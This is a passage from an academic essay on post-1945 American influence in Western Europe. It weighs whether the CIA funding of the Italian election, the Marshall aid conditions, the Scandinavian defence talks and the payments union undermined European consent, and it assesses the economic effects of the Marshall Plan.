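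The vote totals also suggest that the campaign converted fewer people on the left than its admirers thought. The Communists and the still united Socialists had won about 40 per cent in 1946. In 1948 the Popular Front and Saragat's list won 38 per cent between them. The Christian Democrats gained 13 points, but most of these must have come from parties of the centre and right. De Gasperi had told Dunn in February that he was worried an influx of right-wing voters would pull his party away from the centre.

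Vote totals can hide many people switching in opposite directions, and the left might have gained ground if nobody had intervened. Dunn had thought in February that the Communists had made Saragat's group completely ineffective, so its 7 per cent may owe something to foreign help. But the centre parties' lead was so large that about one voter in eight would have had to choose differently to bring them down to half the vote. The American campaign was also not the only influence on voters. The Church was another, as was the Communist takeover in Prague less than two months before polling day, which must have frightened many Italians even without Voice of America broadcasts.

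The next election, in June 1953, offers a rough comparison. The American embassy tried to stay in the background, although the CIA was still paying the centre parties. Then the new ambassador, Clare Boothe Luce, warned in a speech in Milan of "grave consequences" for relations between the two countries if Italians chose totalitarianism of the right or left. Both extremes accused her of meddling, and her British colleague thought she might have done more harm than good. The centre coalition fell from 62 per cent in 1948 to 49.8 per cent and kept a majority of only 16 seats. Some of its 1948 support was evidently a response to an emergency. But some of the biggest gains in 1953 went to the Monarchists and neo-Fascists, who also opposed Moscow.

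The American intervention probably made De Gasperi's victory larger but probably did not cause it. Nobody can be sure, and the result would have been much better evidence of what Italians wanted if the Americans had stayed out.

### Greece and western Germany

The Greek request for aid in March 1947, which State Department officials had helped draft, came from a government with a weak claim to speak for Greece. The Communists and their allies had boycotted the election of March 1946, and about four in ten registered voters stayed away. Allied observers attributed only a minority of the absences to the boycott and judged the election broadly fair, but they came from Britain, France and the United States. British troops had fought the Communist-led resistance in Athens in December 1944 and had stayed to support the governments that followed.

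The Greek ministers certainly wanted American aid, even though Americans drafted the request for it. Their leader, Konstantinos Tsaldaris, had gone to Washington to ask for help in December 1946, and his government was short of money and losing control of the countryside. It is much less certain that the ministers could consent on behalf of the Greeks who were fighting them. In September 1947 American officials pressed the politicians in Athens into a new coalition under a Liberal, Themistoklis Sofoulis. Sofoulis was more moderate, and the change may well have made the government more representative, but the United States had also helped pick the cabinet that received its aid.

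In western Germany, elected politicians could do only what the occupiers allowed. On 1 December 1946, voters in the state of Hesse approved a new constitution. One article transferred coal, steel, energy and the railways to public ownership. General Lucius Clay, who was running the American occupation, had insisted on a separate vote on that article, and about 72 per cent of voters approved the article. Clay then kept the state from carrying it out in full, arguing that a future national government should decide who owned the country's main industries.

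In August 1948 the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, in the British zone, voted to socialise the coal mines. The British had nationalised their own mines the year before, but under American pressure they refused to approve the law.

Clay's argument had some merit, because one state's decision about coal or steel affected every other state and there was no national parliament to settle the matter. But his rule also left existing owners in place until there was one, which was the outcome he preferred. The vote in Hesse is also a reason not to read the trust expressed in the poll of October 1947 as agreement to let the Americans overrule an election. Many of the same people may have trusted the Americans to treat Germany fairly and also voted for an economic policy that the Americans would not allow.

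### Choosing the other side's spokesman

Nolan (2012), in *The Transatlantic Century*, describes an American empire that rested largely on invitation, with "pressure, threats, and covert intervention" added when necessary. This is a fair description of Western Europe as a whole, but the United States used these methods very unevenly, mostly in countries where the inviting government had the strongest domestic opponents.

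One could argue that interference of this kind makes an invitation worthless. Under a similar rule in English law, a seller whose agent was secretly paid by the buyer can cancel the contract without proving that the payment changed the price. An agent paid by both sides may no longer be working for the seller, and the seller should not have to guess. On this view, Italy's invitation is worthless because Washington paid politicians who were negotiating with it on Italy's behalf, whether or not the CIA's money swung the Italian election.

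The comparison is inexact, because a bribe usually gets an agent to do something he would not otherwise have done. De Gasperi had wanted American aid and a break with the Communists for more than a year before the election. The money helped him stay in office but did not obviously change his policy. Moscow also secretly funded the Communists, so there would have been foreign money in Italian politics even without the Americans. But secret funding on both sides did not make the choice a free one.

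The open threat to stop aid is harder to classify. The United States did not owe Italy wheat or dollars, and if Marshall intended to stop the aid, voters were arguably better off knowing. But he had offered the recovery programme in 1947 to governments of every kind, including Communist ones, and the Italian Communists said they would accept aid if it came without political conditions. He made the threat during an election campaign in order to change how people voted. Voters who changed their minds because of it were consenting to an American choice of government as well as to American aid.

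Defenders of Lundestad's thesis can reply that most people favoured the policy anyway. On its own, such support is only hypothetical consent in Pitkin's sense. The reply is more persuasive when it is backed by votes that the United States did little to influence.

The reply is hardly needed for Britain and Norway. No American had helped to put Attlee's government in office. Both main British parties supported the alliance in the 1950 election, so voters who disliked it had few candidates to choose from, but the Communists put up a hundred and lost the two seats they had. Norway's Labour government took the country into NATO in April 1949 and won an absolute majority of seats that October, while the Communists lost all of theirs.

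It holds for France with some reservations. More than seven in ten voters had chosen other parties in 1946, before the Truman Doctrine or the Marshall Plan, and the deputies they elected ratified the treaty by two to one. Caffery's hints in May 1947 did not change who sat in the National Assembly. However, French voters in 1946 were not choosing between alliances, and many who voted Socialist or Christian Democrat would have liked a Europe less dependent on either power.

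It holds only in part for Italy. The Communists' caution in 1947 is good evidence that most Italians wanted American aid, and the centre parties would probably have won in 1948 without foreign help. This suggests public support for the general direction of De Gasperi's policy, but it is weaker evidence of support for the military alliance, which he had not put to the voters in the campaign and which the new parliament approved eleven months after the election.

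There is no reliable way to test what most Greeks wanted during the civil war. In western Germany, the claim that the majority consented does not hold for the first four years, because the one clear vote on a major policy went against the Americans and they overruled it. German consent became much stronger later. Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, signed agreements to rearm within a Western alliance, defended them in the election of September 1953 against Social Democrats who opposed them, and increased his party's share of the vote from 31 to 45 per cent.

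Italians had no such chance to approve the secret payments afterwards. They could judge Marshall's threat in 1953, because they had all heard it, but American investigations did not expose the CIA's funding in detail until the 1970s.

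## Conditions on aid and the freedom to refuse

Attlee's government had a stronger mandate than any other that asked for American money, but in 1945 it had nobody else to borrow from. It got the American loan partly by promising to make the pound convertible into dollars, a promise it could not keep.

### Sterling in the summer of 1947

Most foreigners who sold goods to Britain could freely spend the sterling they earned only in Britain and the countries that shared its currency arrangements. The loan agreement required Britain, within a year, to let them exchange new earnings for dollars. Rosier traces this condition to New York bankers, who urged the American government to use the loan as leverage to secure the dollar's dominance.

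Congress approved the loan on 15 July 1946, so the year ended in July 1947, at a very bad time. Folly notes that world shortages had raised the price of American goods, so the loan bought less than planned, and that a harsh winter and fuel shortages had cut British production. Holders of sterling wanted dollars as much as the British did. They exchanged so much sterling that the chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Dalton, suspended the arrangement after five weeks. Washington accepted the suspension but held back the last $400 million of the loan until December.

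This is the revisionists' best example. American negotiators used Britain's need for dollars to obtain a concession that made the need worse. But rising prices and the coal shortage would have drained the loan anyway, only more slowly, and the United States did not punish Britain for breaking the promise. Sterling did not become generally convertible until the end of 1958, long after Britain had received more Marshall aid than any other country.

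### The terms of Marshall aid

In the summer of 1947 the State Department made its approval of the Paris report depend on six commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). These included specific production targets and stable finances, as well as the lower trade barriers and permanent organisation that Clayton had pressed for. The sixteen governments put all six into the final report.

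Congress then added a longer list of conditions in the *Foreign Assistance Act 1948*. Each country had to sign an agreement with the United States before it could receive regular aid. Each had to promise to balance its budget as soon as practicable, cooperate in reducing trade barriers, and help supply raw materials that the United States was short of. Some clauses were there only to benefit American businesses. For example, at least half the tonnage bought in the United States had to cross the ocean in American ships, if they were available at market rates.

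The agreements were looser than this list suggests. Sir Stafford Cripps, who had replaced Dalton, explained the British one to the House of Commons on 29 June 1948 (Hansard, 1948). A small group representing all the European countries had negotiated a common text in Washington. Britain promised only its "best endeavours" on money and trade, and Cripps said Britain alone would judge what these were. A note attached to the text allowed a budget deficit in any one year, as long as the government meant to balance its budget in the long run.

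Parliament had little time to object. It was to debate the agreement on 5 and 6 July, and 6 July was the last day Britain could sign without losing aid. When Cripps confirmed that a minister would open the debate, the Communist William Gallacher called out, "And then sing, 'Land of Hope and Glory.'"

The two sides also had unequal rights to end the arrangement. If Britain wanted to leave because it thought circumstances had fundamentally changed, it had to consult for three months and then give six months' notice. The American administrator had to end aid, including goods already on order, whenever he decided that it no longer served the American national interest. That is normal for a gift, but it meant that no government could count on the next year's aid.

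The Americans were more patient on trade than their promises to Congress implied. They let Western European countries lower barriers among themselves first and keep restrictions on American goods for years, because the Europeans were short of dollars.

They were stricter about trade with Eastern Europe. The Act told the administrator to withhold, as far as practicable, supplies that would go into products the United States refused to sell there for security reasons. If Washington would not license the sale of a machine to Poland, a French firm building the same machine for Poland could not expect Marshall steel for it. Western Europe had traditionally bought grain, timber and coal from the East and needed something to sell in return. A tougher American law of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but it let presidents make exceptions, and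 they did. From 1950 the allies negotiated their lists of banned goods in a committee in Paris, where the British and French argued for shorter lists than the Americans wanted.

### Counterpart funds

Counterpart funds, the local currency that governments set aside to match Marshall aid, gave the United States its most direct leverage over domestic policy. Suppose a French miller wanted American wheat. The French government sent the request to the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the agency that ran the Marshall Plan. Ritschl explains that the ECA judged the request against its priorities. If the ECA approved, it paid the American supplier in dollars. The miller paid for the wheat in francs, and the government put francs equal to the value of the grant into a special account. The ECA took 5 per cent for its expenses and for buying raw materials. The government could spend the other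 95 per cent only on purposes the ECA had agreed to.

The real gift was the wheat, so the francs did not make France any richer. But a government short of tax revenue badly wanted to spend them on projects such as power stations. Leaving them in the account or using them to pay off debt took money out of circulation and slowed inflation. American officials could therefore influence both what a government built and how tightly it ran its finances.

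It is hard to say how often Washington used its veto, because governments tended not to propose what they expected the ECA to reject, and the ECA could delay a release without refusing it. In 1948 American officials held up money for France while they waited for promises of tighter budgets. However, the French government's weakness gave it leverage. Carew (1987), in *Labour under the Marshall Plan*, found that the Americans had to ease the pressure from time to time because they might otherwise have brought down the government and got one hostile to the United States.

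In Britain the ECA wanted to spend counterpart funds on investment projects but had to accept that 99 per cent went to paying off government debt. Carew still regards this as a form of American discipline, because none of the money went to welfare programmes and the Labour government later cut its plans for housing, health and education. American officials, however, complained that the British were deliberately creating debt so that they could pay it off with the funds. Richard Bissell, a senior ECA official, thought the agency had wasted its best chance to put pressure on European governments, though he later decided the funds had sometimes worked very well. The British could also pay for welfare out of taxes, and the National Health Service opened on 5 July 1948, the day before Britain signed the aid agreement.

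Relations were worse in southern Europe. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Implementing the Marshall Plan* (2014), American missions in Greece, Italy and Turkey often clashed with the local governments over methods or money, while West German and American officials generally agreed. The veto was real, but it usually led to bargaining, except in Greece, where the government depended on American help to survive a civil war.

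### Bevin's third force

A government that disliked these conditions might have looked for a way to manage without the Americans. In January 1948 Bevin described one to the cabinet, in papers reprinted in Democratiya's *Ernest Bevin's Third Force Memos* (2007). Britain would lead a union of Western European countries and draw on the resources of its colonies. He thought the group could in time become as powerful as the United States and the Soviet Union and show that it was "not subservient" to either.

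The plan was meant to balance the United States, but Bevin wrote in the same paper that material aid would have to come mainly from there. The plan also depended on people in the colonies, and he did not suggest asking them. A third force might have made Western Europe freer to refuse American terms while leaving Africans with no more say than before.

Some people doubted that Bevin meant it. Christopher Mayhew, his junior minister, later said that they had taken up the idea only to save Bevin from defeat inside the Labour Party, where many members distrusted the United States. Alan Johnson, who edited the papers for Democratiya, thinks this underrates Bevin's long hostility to Stalinism and his wish for a social democratic answer to it. The two accounts are compatible, since Bevin could have hoped for an independent Europe eventually and still found the phrase useful at party meetings.

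Johnson cites the historian Hugh Wilford, who attributes the end of the third force idea to the worsening Cold War, Britain's economic weakness and Labour's own reluctance to get more involved in Europe. The military chiefs also refused to send British troops to the continent, and without them a third force would have existed largely in name. By October 1949 Bevin was telling the cabinet that Western Europe and the Commonwealth could not stand apart from the United States.

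Washington had not forbidden the attempt. Some American officials, including Hickerson and Kennan, wanted a more independent Europe than the Europeans could build.

### The Swedish proposal

The Scandinavians got much further with an alternative of their own. According to *Nordic or North Atlantic Alliance?* (Skodvin 1990), neutrality had been almost an unwritten part of the constitution in Norway, Denmark and Sweden, and many people still believed in it after the war. Sweden had stayed out of the fighting and had one of the strongest armed forces among Europe's smaller countries, though its air force badly lacked radar.

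When the three prime ministers met in Stockholm on 9 and 10 May 1948, the Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, persuaded the Norwegian and Danish leaders to consider a defence union that would belong to no other bloc and keep out of any war between the great powers. Halvard Lange, the Norwegian foreign minister whose alarm in March had helped Bevin, threatened to resign, and so did the defence minister, Jens Christian Hauge. Norway withdrew its agreement within days. But the idea was popular, and in September the three governments set up a committee to study it.

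According to Folly, the diplomat Erik Boheman made Sweden's case in London by arguing that Moscow would leave Scandinavia alone if it believed that its enemies would not use the region as a base. He added that the Western powers could do nothing for Scandinavia in a war, whereas the three countries together could put up serious resistance. Denmark found the idea attractive because Sweden was much closer than the United States. The Norwegian military had bitter memories of Sweden's cooperation with Germany during the occupation and preferred to plan with the British.

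Some American diplomats tried to frighten the Swedes. One told a group of businessmen that in a war their factories would be bombed out of existence to keep them from the Soviets. The ambassador in Stockholm threatened to withhold supplies. These threats stopped in the summer of 1948.

Britain's military chiefs, however, rather liked the Swedish plan. They had no forces to spare for Norway and repeatedly advised that a strong neutral bloc would be better than having Norway and Denmark in the Atlantic pact without Sweden. The Foreign Office spent months on a compromise, under which Norway and Denmark would belong to both pacts and Sweden would fight only if someone attacked Scandinavia itself. The Foreign Office never found the right moment to propose it. So the Western powers had no common plan to draw Scandinavia in.

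In early January 1949 the prime ministers met again at Karlstad in Sweden. *The Ambassador in Denmark (Marvel) to the Acting Secretary of State* (Marvel, 1949) records what Denmark's foreign minister told the American ambassador about the result. Each country would declare war if anyone attacked one of the others. Sweden's obligations would end if any member joined the Atlantic pact. Norway had also made it a condition that the United States agree to supply the group with arms. Marvel replied that there was little hope of this.

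Washington soon confirmed it. Lovett (1949), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Norway*, told the three governments that the United States would favour a Scandinavian pact if its members remained free to join a larger one. American weapons would go first to countries that qualified under the Vandenberg Resolution and to those, such as Greece and Turkey, that already had American commitments. None would be left for other countries for the foreseeable future, and he hoped the Scandinavians had "no illusions" about this. According to a CIA summary from the same period, Marvel wanted to go further and "torpedo" the next conference by pressing Norway to walk out.

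The talks failed at Copenhagen and Oslo in the last ten days of January, and there was no sign that Washington had taken his advice. Norway wanted closer ties to the West than Sweden would allow, and the Swedes could not promise the American weapons. On 29 January, while the governments were meeting in Oslo, the Soviet Union sent Norway a note warning it against the Atlantic pact. Lange had already said publicly that Norway was considering the pact.

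### Norway, Denmark and Sweden choose

Lange went to Washington to find out what each choice would bring. On 11 February Acheson, joined by Hickerson and Bohlen, told him that the decision was entirely Norway's. Acheson said that the United States would never use military aid to induce a country to take a position, but that requests for weapons already came to three or four times the supply, so it had to set priorities. Lange asked whether this meant that a separate Scandinavian group would hardly be considered for quite a long time. Acheson agreed that to a very considerable extent it did.

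Lange and his ambassador both said they had felt no pressure. They knew a stenographer was recording them, and they were hoping for free weapons, so their statements are weak evidence by themselves. *A summary of British commentaries on the discussions held by Lange* (Khramelashvili 1949), a Soviet diplomat's digest of the London press, cites a British report that America was threatening to cut Norway off from military supplies. It also reports that Lange told the *Daily Telegraph* that the United States would obviously refuse to arm a Scandinavian bloc outside the pact.

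The shortage of weapons was real, and the United States did not owe Norway any. But the shortage doesn't explain why Lovett wanted the Scandinavians to remain free to join a larger pact. American officials preferred the Atlantic alliance, and they knew that Norway would not accept the Swedish plan without American arms. They declined to make Norway's main alternative workable, though they did not threaten the country with harm. Lange told Acheson that Norway could train its own soldiers and put up its own buildings, but that also having to pay in full for foreign equipment would "break our neck economically speaking".

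Norway insisted that it would allow no foreign bases on its soil unless it was attacked or threatened with attack, and Acheson accepted this. He also said that no member would have to raise its forces to a fixed level, and that Norway could join later if it preferred. A few days later Bevin tried to talk Lange out of joining the negotiations immediately, because he feared that small countries would delay the treaty and discover that Britain had no plan to defend them.

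Norway's governing Labour Party voted for cooperation with the Western democracies on 20 February. According to a correspondent in Oslo cited in the N.Z. Press Association's *Norwegian Treaty with West*, the government was moving quickly to help shape the final text, get the highest possible priority for American weapons, and avoid appearing shaken by the Soviet note.

The Press' *Scandinavia and Pact* (1949) relays a Danish newspaper's report that a last meeting of the prime ministers of Denmark, Norway and Sweden in Oslo had ended the attempt at a joint policy. Denmark was the least free of the three to refuse the Atlantic alliance. Its government had wanted a Nordic pact most, but Norway's decision to join the alliance had ended that plan, and Sweden would not make a pact with Denmark alone. The Danes could join the alliance or stand by themselves on the approaches to the Baltic, and they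 joined. Sweden returned to neutrality and rearmed.

According to Folly's summary, historians of Scandinavia mostly explain this outcome by domestic politics, geography and tradition, and less by foreign pressure. All three governments had heard the same American warning about arms but did not all make the same choice, which supports this explanation. Even so, Norway might have stayed in the talks longer if Lovett had promised to equip a neutral bloc.

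### What staying out cost

Sweden and Ireland both took Marshall aid but refused to join the alliance, and neither lost its aid in 1949. *The North Atlantic Pact*, an American paper of 20 March 1949, stated that the pact had no formal connection to the recovery programme, because some countries in the programme would not be joining the pact.

Sweden mainly lost access to free weapons. That October the U.S. Congress passed a military aid act whose first title covered North Atlantic Treaty countries, and Sweden had to pay for its own rearmament. It could afford to because the war had left its factories intact and it built many of its own aircraft. The U.S. government soon became friendlier, and in 1952 it agreed to sell Sweden military equipment.

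Swedish neutrality was also less complete than it looked. The government quietly went along with much of the Western embargo on strategic goods, and a Swedish commission reported in 1994 that the armed forces had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war. Sweden remained free to make its own decisions, but it gained some American goodwill through policies that it hid from its voters.

Ireland refused for a different reason. Its government said it could not join an alliance with Britain while Northern Ireland remained part of the United Kingdom. It offered the United States a separate treaty, but Washington was not interested. Ireland had signed its *Economic Co-operation Agreement between the United States of America and Ireland* (1948) the previous June and kept receiving aid under it, mostly as loans. The aid stopped in January 1952, a few months before the Marshall Plan was due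 to end, after Dublin declined to give the mutual security assurances that a new American law required. About 6 million Irish pounds remained in its counterpart account. Ireland needed the approval of Congress to spend them, as the U.S. Code's *Irish counterpart account; approval of disposition* records, but so did every other country with money left over.

These are mild penalties, though both countries could refuse more safely than most. Ireland lay behind Britain, and a Soviet army would have had to cross several NATO members to reach it. Sweden gained some cover from Norway and Denmark, which had joined NATO. Neither case shows what Washington would have done if France had chosen neutrality, since the alliance could hardly have defended the continent without French territory. The nearest evidence is Marshall's 1948 warning to Italian voters, which was much less tolerant.

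### Prague and Helsinki

Czechoslovakia and Finland wanted to accept an American offer but could not. In early July 1947 the Czechoslovak cabinet, under a Communist prime minister, voted unanimously to attend the Paris conference on Marshall's proposal. Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow and told them he would regard attendance as a hostile act. The cabinet reversed its decision the next day.

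According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union officially objected that countries would have to reveal their economic plans and so give up some of their sovereignty. The worry was reasonable, as Boland and others in Paris soon found. But the Czechoslovaks had weighed it for themselves before Moscow overruled them.

Finland declined the same invitation, saying it wanted to stay out of disputes between the great powers. It had fought the Soviet Union twice since 1939, was paying it heavy reparations, and still had a Soviet-led control commission in Helsinki. Finland kept its parliament and free elections, and later obtained some American loans. It had more freedom than Czechoslovakia, but it had to guess what Moscow would tolerate before making any major foreign policy decision.

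The American treatment of Sweden differed in kind from the Soviet treatment of Czechoslovakia. The United States put Sweden last in line for American weapons, while the Soviet Union stopped Czechoslovakia from accepting help that another country had offered.

### Did dependence make refusal unreal?

Revisionists can accept all this and still object that Western Europe as a whole had no real choice. Their argument has four premises:

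1. Western European governments needed imports that they could buy only with dollars.
2. Only the United States could provide enough dollars.
3. American officials knew this and used it to get terms that suited the United States.
4. A government that cannot refuse without unbearable loss has not freely agreed.

European countries needed dollars, but some needed them much more than others. Italy and France were running out of money for bread in 1947, while Switzerland joined the European recovery organisation but took no aid. The Congressional Research Service notes that by 1947 industrial production had returned to its pre-war level in many countries, though not in France, Italy, western Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands. Refusing aid would have meant harsher rationing and slower rebuilding in Britain, and might have led to hunger and a revolt in Italy.

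The second premise is close to the truth. The World Bank lent France $250 million in May 1947, but most of the money it could lend was American too. American limits on trade with the East also made it somewhat harder for Western Europe to earn enough to do without aid.

The evidence for the third is mixed. It is strongest for sterling convertibility and for the joint organisation that several governments accepted reluctantly in Paris, and weaker for counterpart funds, because the French and British both resisted with some success. Most Marshall aid was also a gift, which is evidence against exploitation.

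The fourth premise goes too far if it means that consent given in desperate need is always worthless, since a patient can validly consent to emergency surgery. Dependence on dollars explains why governments took the aid, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they joined NATO, since by March 1949 Washington had said that countries could receive aid without joining. To apply the premise to NATO, a revisionist has to rely on fear of the Soviet Union instead.

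The usual reply, which is largely right, is that the danger came from war damage and the Soviet Union, and the United States only offered help. Germany had started the war, and Stalin had imposed a government on Romania in early 1945, more than two years before Marshall's speech. The United States was therefore like a passing ship that finds another in trouble.

But the Americans added to these pressures. By stopping Lend-Lease abruptly, they turned Britain's dollar shortage into an emergency, although they had never promised to continue the aid in peacetime. Making sterling convertible, a condition of the American loan, worsened the shortage in 1947. Revisionists add that Moscow was partly reacting to American moves, and the Soviet note to Norway in January 1949 is a fair example, since it responded to the proposed Atlantic pact. An offer of protection could therefore put a small country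 in more danger. Still, American moves explain only some of the Soviet pressure, and Norway's government had asked what help it could expect almost a year before the note arrived.

The United States did not create most of the danger, as the reply shows, but its terms could still have been unfair. The aid cost the recipients little money, but it gave the United States a say in their budgets and trade that no Western European government would have granted in normal times. Greece conceded the most because it was in the weakest position to argue. Britain made its largest concessions in 1945, when the Americans had not yet decided that they needed a strong Western Europe and saw less reason to be generous.

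## What the weaker states gained

Whether the American terms were fair depends partly on what the Europeans got in return. They hoped for a faster recovery, and for protection against the Soviet Union and, especially in France, against Germany. These gains are hard to measure because Western Europe would have changed a great deal after 1945 under almost any arrangement.

### The Marshall Plan and the recovery

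Early accounts credited the Marshall Plan with nearly everything good that followed it. In 1970, the British writer Richard Mayne called the aid "a precondition of all later affluence" (quoted in Bianchi and Giorcelli, *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, 2023).

The economic historian Alan Milward attacked this view in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe 1945-51* (1984). He pointed out that most of Western Europe had repaired its factories, mines and railways before Congress voted any Marshall money, and that investment was already high. In his view, governments ran short of dollars in 1947 because they were recovering so fast and buying so much American machinery. He also calculated what each country could have imported without the aid, and found that most could have kept buying the machinery by cutting other dollar imports, mainly food, but that France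 and the Netherlands could not.

Milward's argument fits western Germany and Italy poorly. West German industry in 1947 was producing only about a third as much as in 1938, and in Italy, according to Bianchi and Giorcelli, hardly any rebuilding of roads and railways began before the Marshall Plan. His calculation also assumes that governments could have cut food imports and survived, but the French and Italian cabinets of 1947 were already struggling to maintain the bread ration.

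Milward shows that Marshall aid did not start Europe's recovery. But some of the recovery he dates to before 1948 depended on American loans and relief from the previous two years, which Lundestad found to be larger per year than Marshall aid.

The sums were also too small to have transformed Europe just by paying for investment. Italy's aid over the whole period came to 11.5 per cent of its 1948 output. Even if every dollar had paid for a road or machine that Italy would otherwise have gone without, and these had earned 15 per cent a year, the aid would have raised Italian output in 1952 by only about 1.7 per cent. Output actually grew by roughly a third between 1948 and 1952.

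The American economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about the recipients as a group. They found that the aid relieved shortages and added to investment, but not by much, and thought it had a larger effect on economic policy. Many European politicians had come out of the Depression distrusting markets, and a government short of dollars is tempted to ration imports and control prices. The aid let governments keep importing while they stabilised their currencies and lifted controls, and American officials pressed reluctant governments to make these changes. De Long and Eichengreen suggested that Europe might otherwise have followed Argentina, which was richer than much of Europe in 1945, kept heavy controls under Juan Perón, and fell behind.

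This is plausible but very hard to test. Eichengreen and the economist Marc Uzan had found in 1992 that countries with a lot of Marshall aid recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries. Extra investment, imports and repairs explained little of the difference, so they attributed it mainly to financial stability and freer markets. With so few countries to compare, other causes are hard to rule out. Argentina differed from Europe in many ways besides receiving no aid. And in Italy, the credit squeeze that ended the post-war inflation began in the autumn of 1947, months before any Marshall money arrived.

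De Long and Eichengreen's explanation is also hard to reconcile with British and French success in resisting American conditions. If Washington often gave way, its pressure can't have changed policy much, and the breathing space the money provided must have mattered more. To the extent that the pressure did work, European governments gained from the part of the Marshall Plan they had liked least.

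A small amount of aid can matter a lot if it buys something scarce. A mill with looms and workers but no cotton produces nothing, so its first bales are worth far more than their price. Ritschl cites the German economic historians Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim, who argued that raw materials imported under the Marshall Plan sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing. He also cites Eichengreen and Uzan's warning that most such effects were probably temporary and may not have been large.

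### Bombs, grants and Italian farms

Bianchi and Giorcelli avoided some of these problems by comparing provinces within Italy, where about three-quarters of Marshall aid consisted of grants for rebuilding public infrastructure. They collected the records of all 14,912 projects and matched them with figures on farming and industry from before and after the war.

Officials may have sent more money to the provinces with the best prospects, so simply comparing provinces would be misleading. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore used wartime bombing to separate the effect of the money from that of those prospects. Until Italy surrendered in September 1943, the Allies mostly bombed industrial cities, so richer provinces suffered most. Afterwards they bombed roads, railways and German troops to help their armies advance up the peninsula. The number of these later bombs that fell on a province depended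 mainly on the location of the front and of German supply routes. Of 22 measures of a province's pre-war economy, 16 were correlated with the early bombing, but only one, the number of tractors, was correlated with the later bombing.

Provinces that received more of the later bombing suffered more damage and then received larger grants. An extra 1,681 tons of bombs, one standard deviation, was associated with about 22 per cent more reconstruction money. After 1952 it was also associated with about 10 per cent more wheat and maize and 19 per cent more grapes than the pre-war average would suggest. Output of perishable fruit rose most, while output of nuts, which keep for a long time, did not clearly change, as one would expect if the benefit came from faster transport. Farms in these provinces also bought more tractors and employed fewer people, and more small industrial firms opened.

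One of the projects rebuilt the railway between Carmagnola and Fossano, in the north-west, and added a second track, which made it easier for local winemakers to reach other markets. The work was not finished until 1956, so anyone who measured the Marshall Plan's effects in 1952 would have missed this benefit.

The method assumes that the later bombing affected farms only through the grants, which nobody can test directly. Bianchi and Giorcelli argue that any other effect would have appeared soon after the raids, whereas the provinces began to diverge only when the first new roads and railways opened, about ten years later. This argument answers most alternative explanations well. But the bombing also changed what the money could buy. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80 per cent of their grants on new infrastructure, compared with 2 per cent in the least bombed fifth. A province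 that had lost its old railway could build a better one, so the same grant might have done much less in a province with little damage.

The estimates for wine and grapes are also less certain than those for wheat and maize. More importantly, a comparison between provinces cannot show how much Italy gained as a whole. Farmers in one province may have made some of their extra sales at the expense of farmers in another, and the Italian government might have built the same railways several years later without American grants. Still, the results are good evidence that the grants did lasting good in the provinces that received them, which one would not expect from Milward's account.

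The Italians had limited control over how they received this benefit. Italian and American officials drew up the annual programmes together, but the ECA then approved each project without further input from the Italian government.

### Catching up with the United States

Lundestad compared the size of the main Western European economies with that of the American economy in 1950 and 1975. The last column of the table uses his figures to calculate how much faster than the American economy each one grew per year. West Germany's economy, for example, grew relative to the American economy by a factor of 19/11, or about 1.73, which means it grew about 2.2 per cent a year faster over the 25 years.

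| Country | Output as a share of American output, 1950 | The same, 1975 | Annual growth relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 11% | 19% | 2.2% faster |
| France | 11% | 16% | 1.5% faster |
| Britain | 14% | 12% | 0.6% slower |

West Germany and France gained on the United States while under its protection, over a quarter of a century in which the American economy more than doubled. These figures are strong evidence against the view that the United States kept Western Europe weak.

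The figures do not justify crediting American leadership with the growth. All three countries belonged to the same alliance and received Marshall aid. Britain received the most aid and had the closest relations with Washington, yet it lost ground, so American leadership alone cannot explain why West Germany grew faster.

Catch-up growth explains much of the difference. A country that is behind can copy machines and methods developed elsewhere and move workers from small farms into factories, where they produce far more. France and West Germany had many more people on farms than Britain. West Germany was also still recovering in 1950, with damaged cities and millions of refugees looking for work, so it could grow quickly for reasons that had little to do with NATO or the dollar.

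To separate the effects of catch-up growth from those of American leadership, we would need similar countries that had not come under that leadership. Neither Finland nor Spain took part in the Marshall Plan, and Finland also stayed out of NATO. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person between 1950 and 1973 grew slightly faster in Finland than in France, and faster in Spain than in West Germany. This suggests that a country could do very well without joining everything the Americans led. But neither country was really outside the arrangement, because Spain received American aid from 1953 in return for bases, and both sold goods to Western European neighbours whose recovery the Americans had helped to finance. The Soviet bloc differed from Western Europe in too many other ways to serve as a comparison.

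### A payments union that favoured European goods

The European Payments Union, which began operating in July 1950, is a clearer example of a gain that depended on American consent. After the war most European currencies could not be freely exchanged, and governments traded through about 200 agreements between pairs of countries. If Italy earned French francs by selling fruit to France, it could not use them to pay for Belgian steel. Each government therefore tried to balance its trade with every other country separately, usually by restricting imports.

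The union added up these debts every month and cancelled as many as possible. Suppose France owed Italy $100 million, Italy owed Belgium $100 million and Belgium owed France $100 million. Under separate agreements, all three might have had to find gold or cut imports, but the union would cancel all three debts. A country that still had a deficit with the other members as a group could settle part of it on credit, but it had to pay a growing share in gold or dollars as the deficit rose. In the winter of 1950 West Germany used up its normal credit, and the members lent it another $120 million while it brought its imports under control. It repaid the loan within months.

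Members also removed import quotas on each other's goods while keeping quotas on American goods. A French firm might be free to buy a German machine but need permission to buy a cheaper one from Ohio. The United States gave the union $350 million in working capital, so American taxpayers helped pay for a system that discriminated against American exporters. The US Treasury disliked the idea, but the ECA thought a recovering Europe was worth the lost sales.

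Revisionists who stress America's search for markets can reply that Washington was investing in better customers. When the main members made their currencies convertible at the end of 1958, the union closed and American goods became easier to sell. This is a reasonable account of American motives, but the Europeans still got eight years of protection from American competition, which Washington could have refused to allow.

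Trade among the members more than doubled during those years. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the members were producing more. They might also have managed without the union by making their currencies convertible sooner, but that was risky. Britain had tried it in the summer of 1947 and suspended convertibility after about five weeks because it was losing dollars too quickly.

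### Why the largest ally paid most

The security the alliance provided is harder to measure. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member, but the allied negotiators of 1948 had found no evidence that it was planning to. The alliance may have deterred an attack, or the Soviet Union may never have intended one. Each ally's defence spending, however, can be measured.

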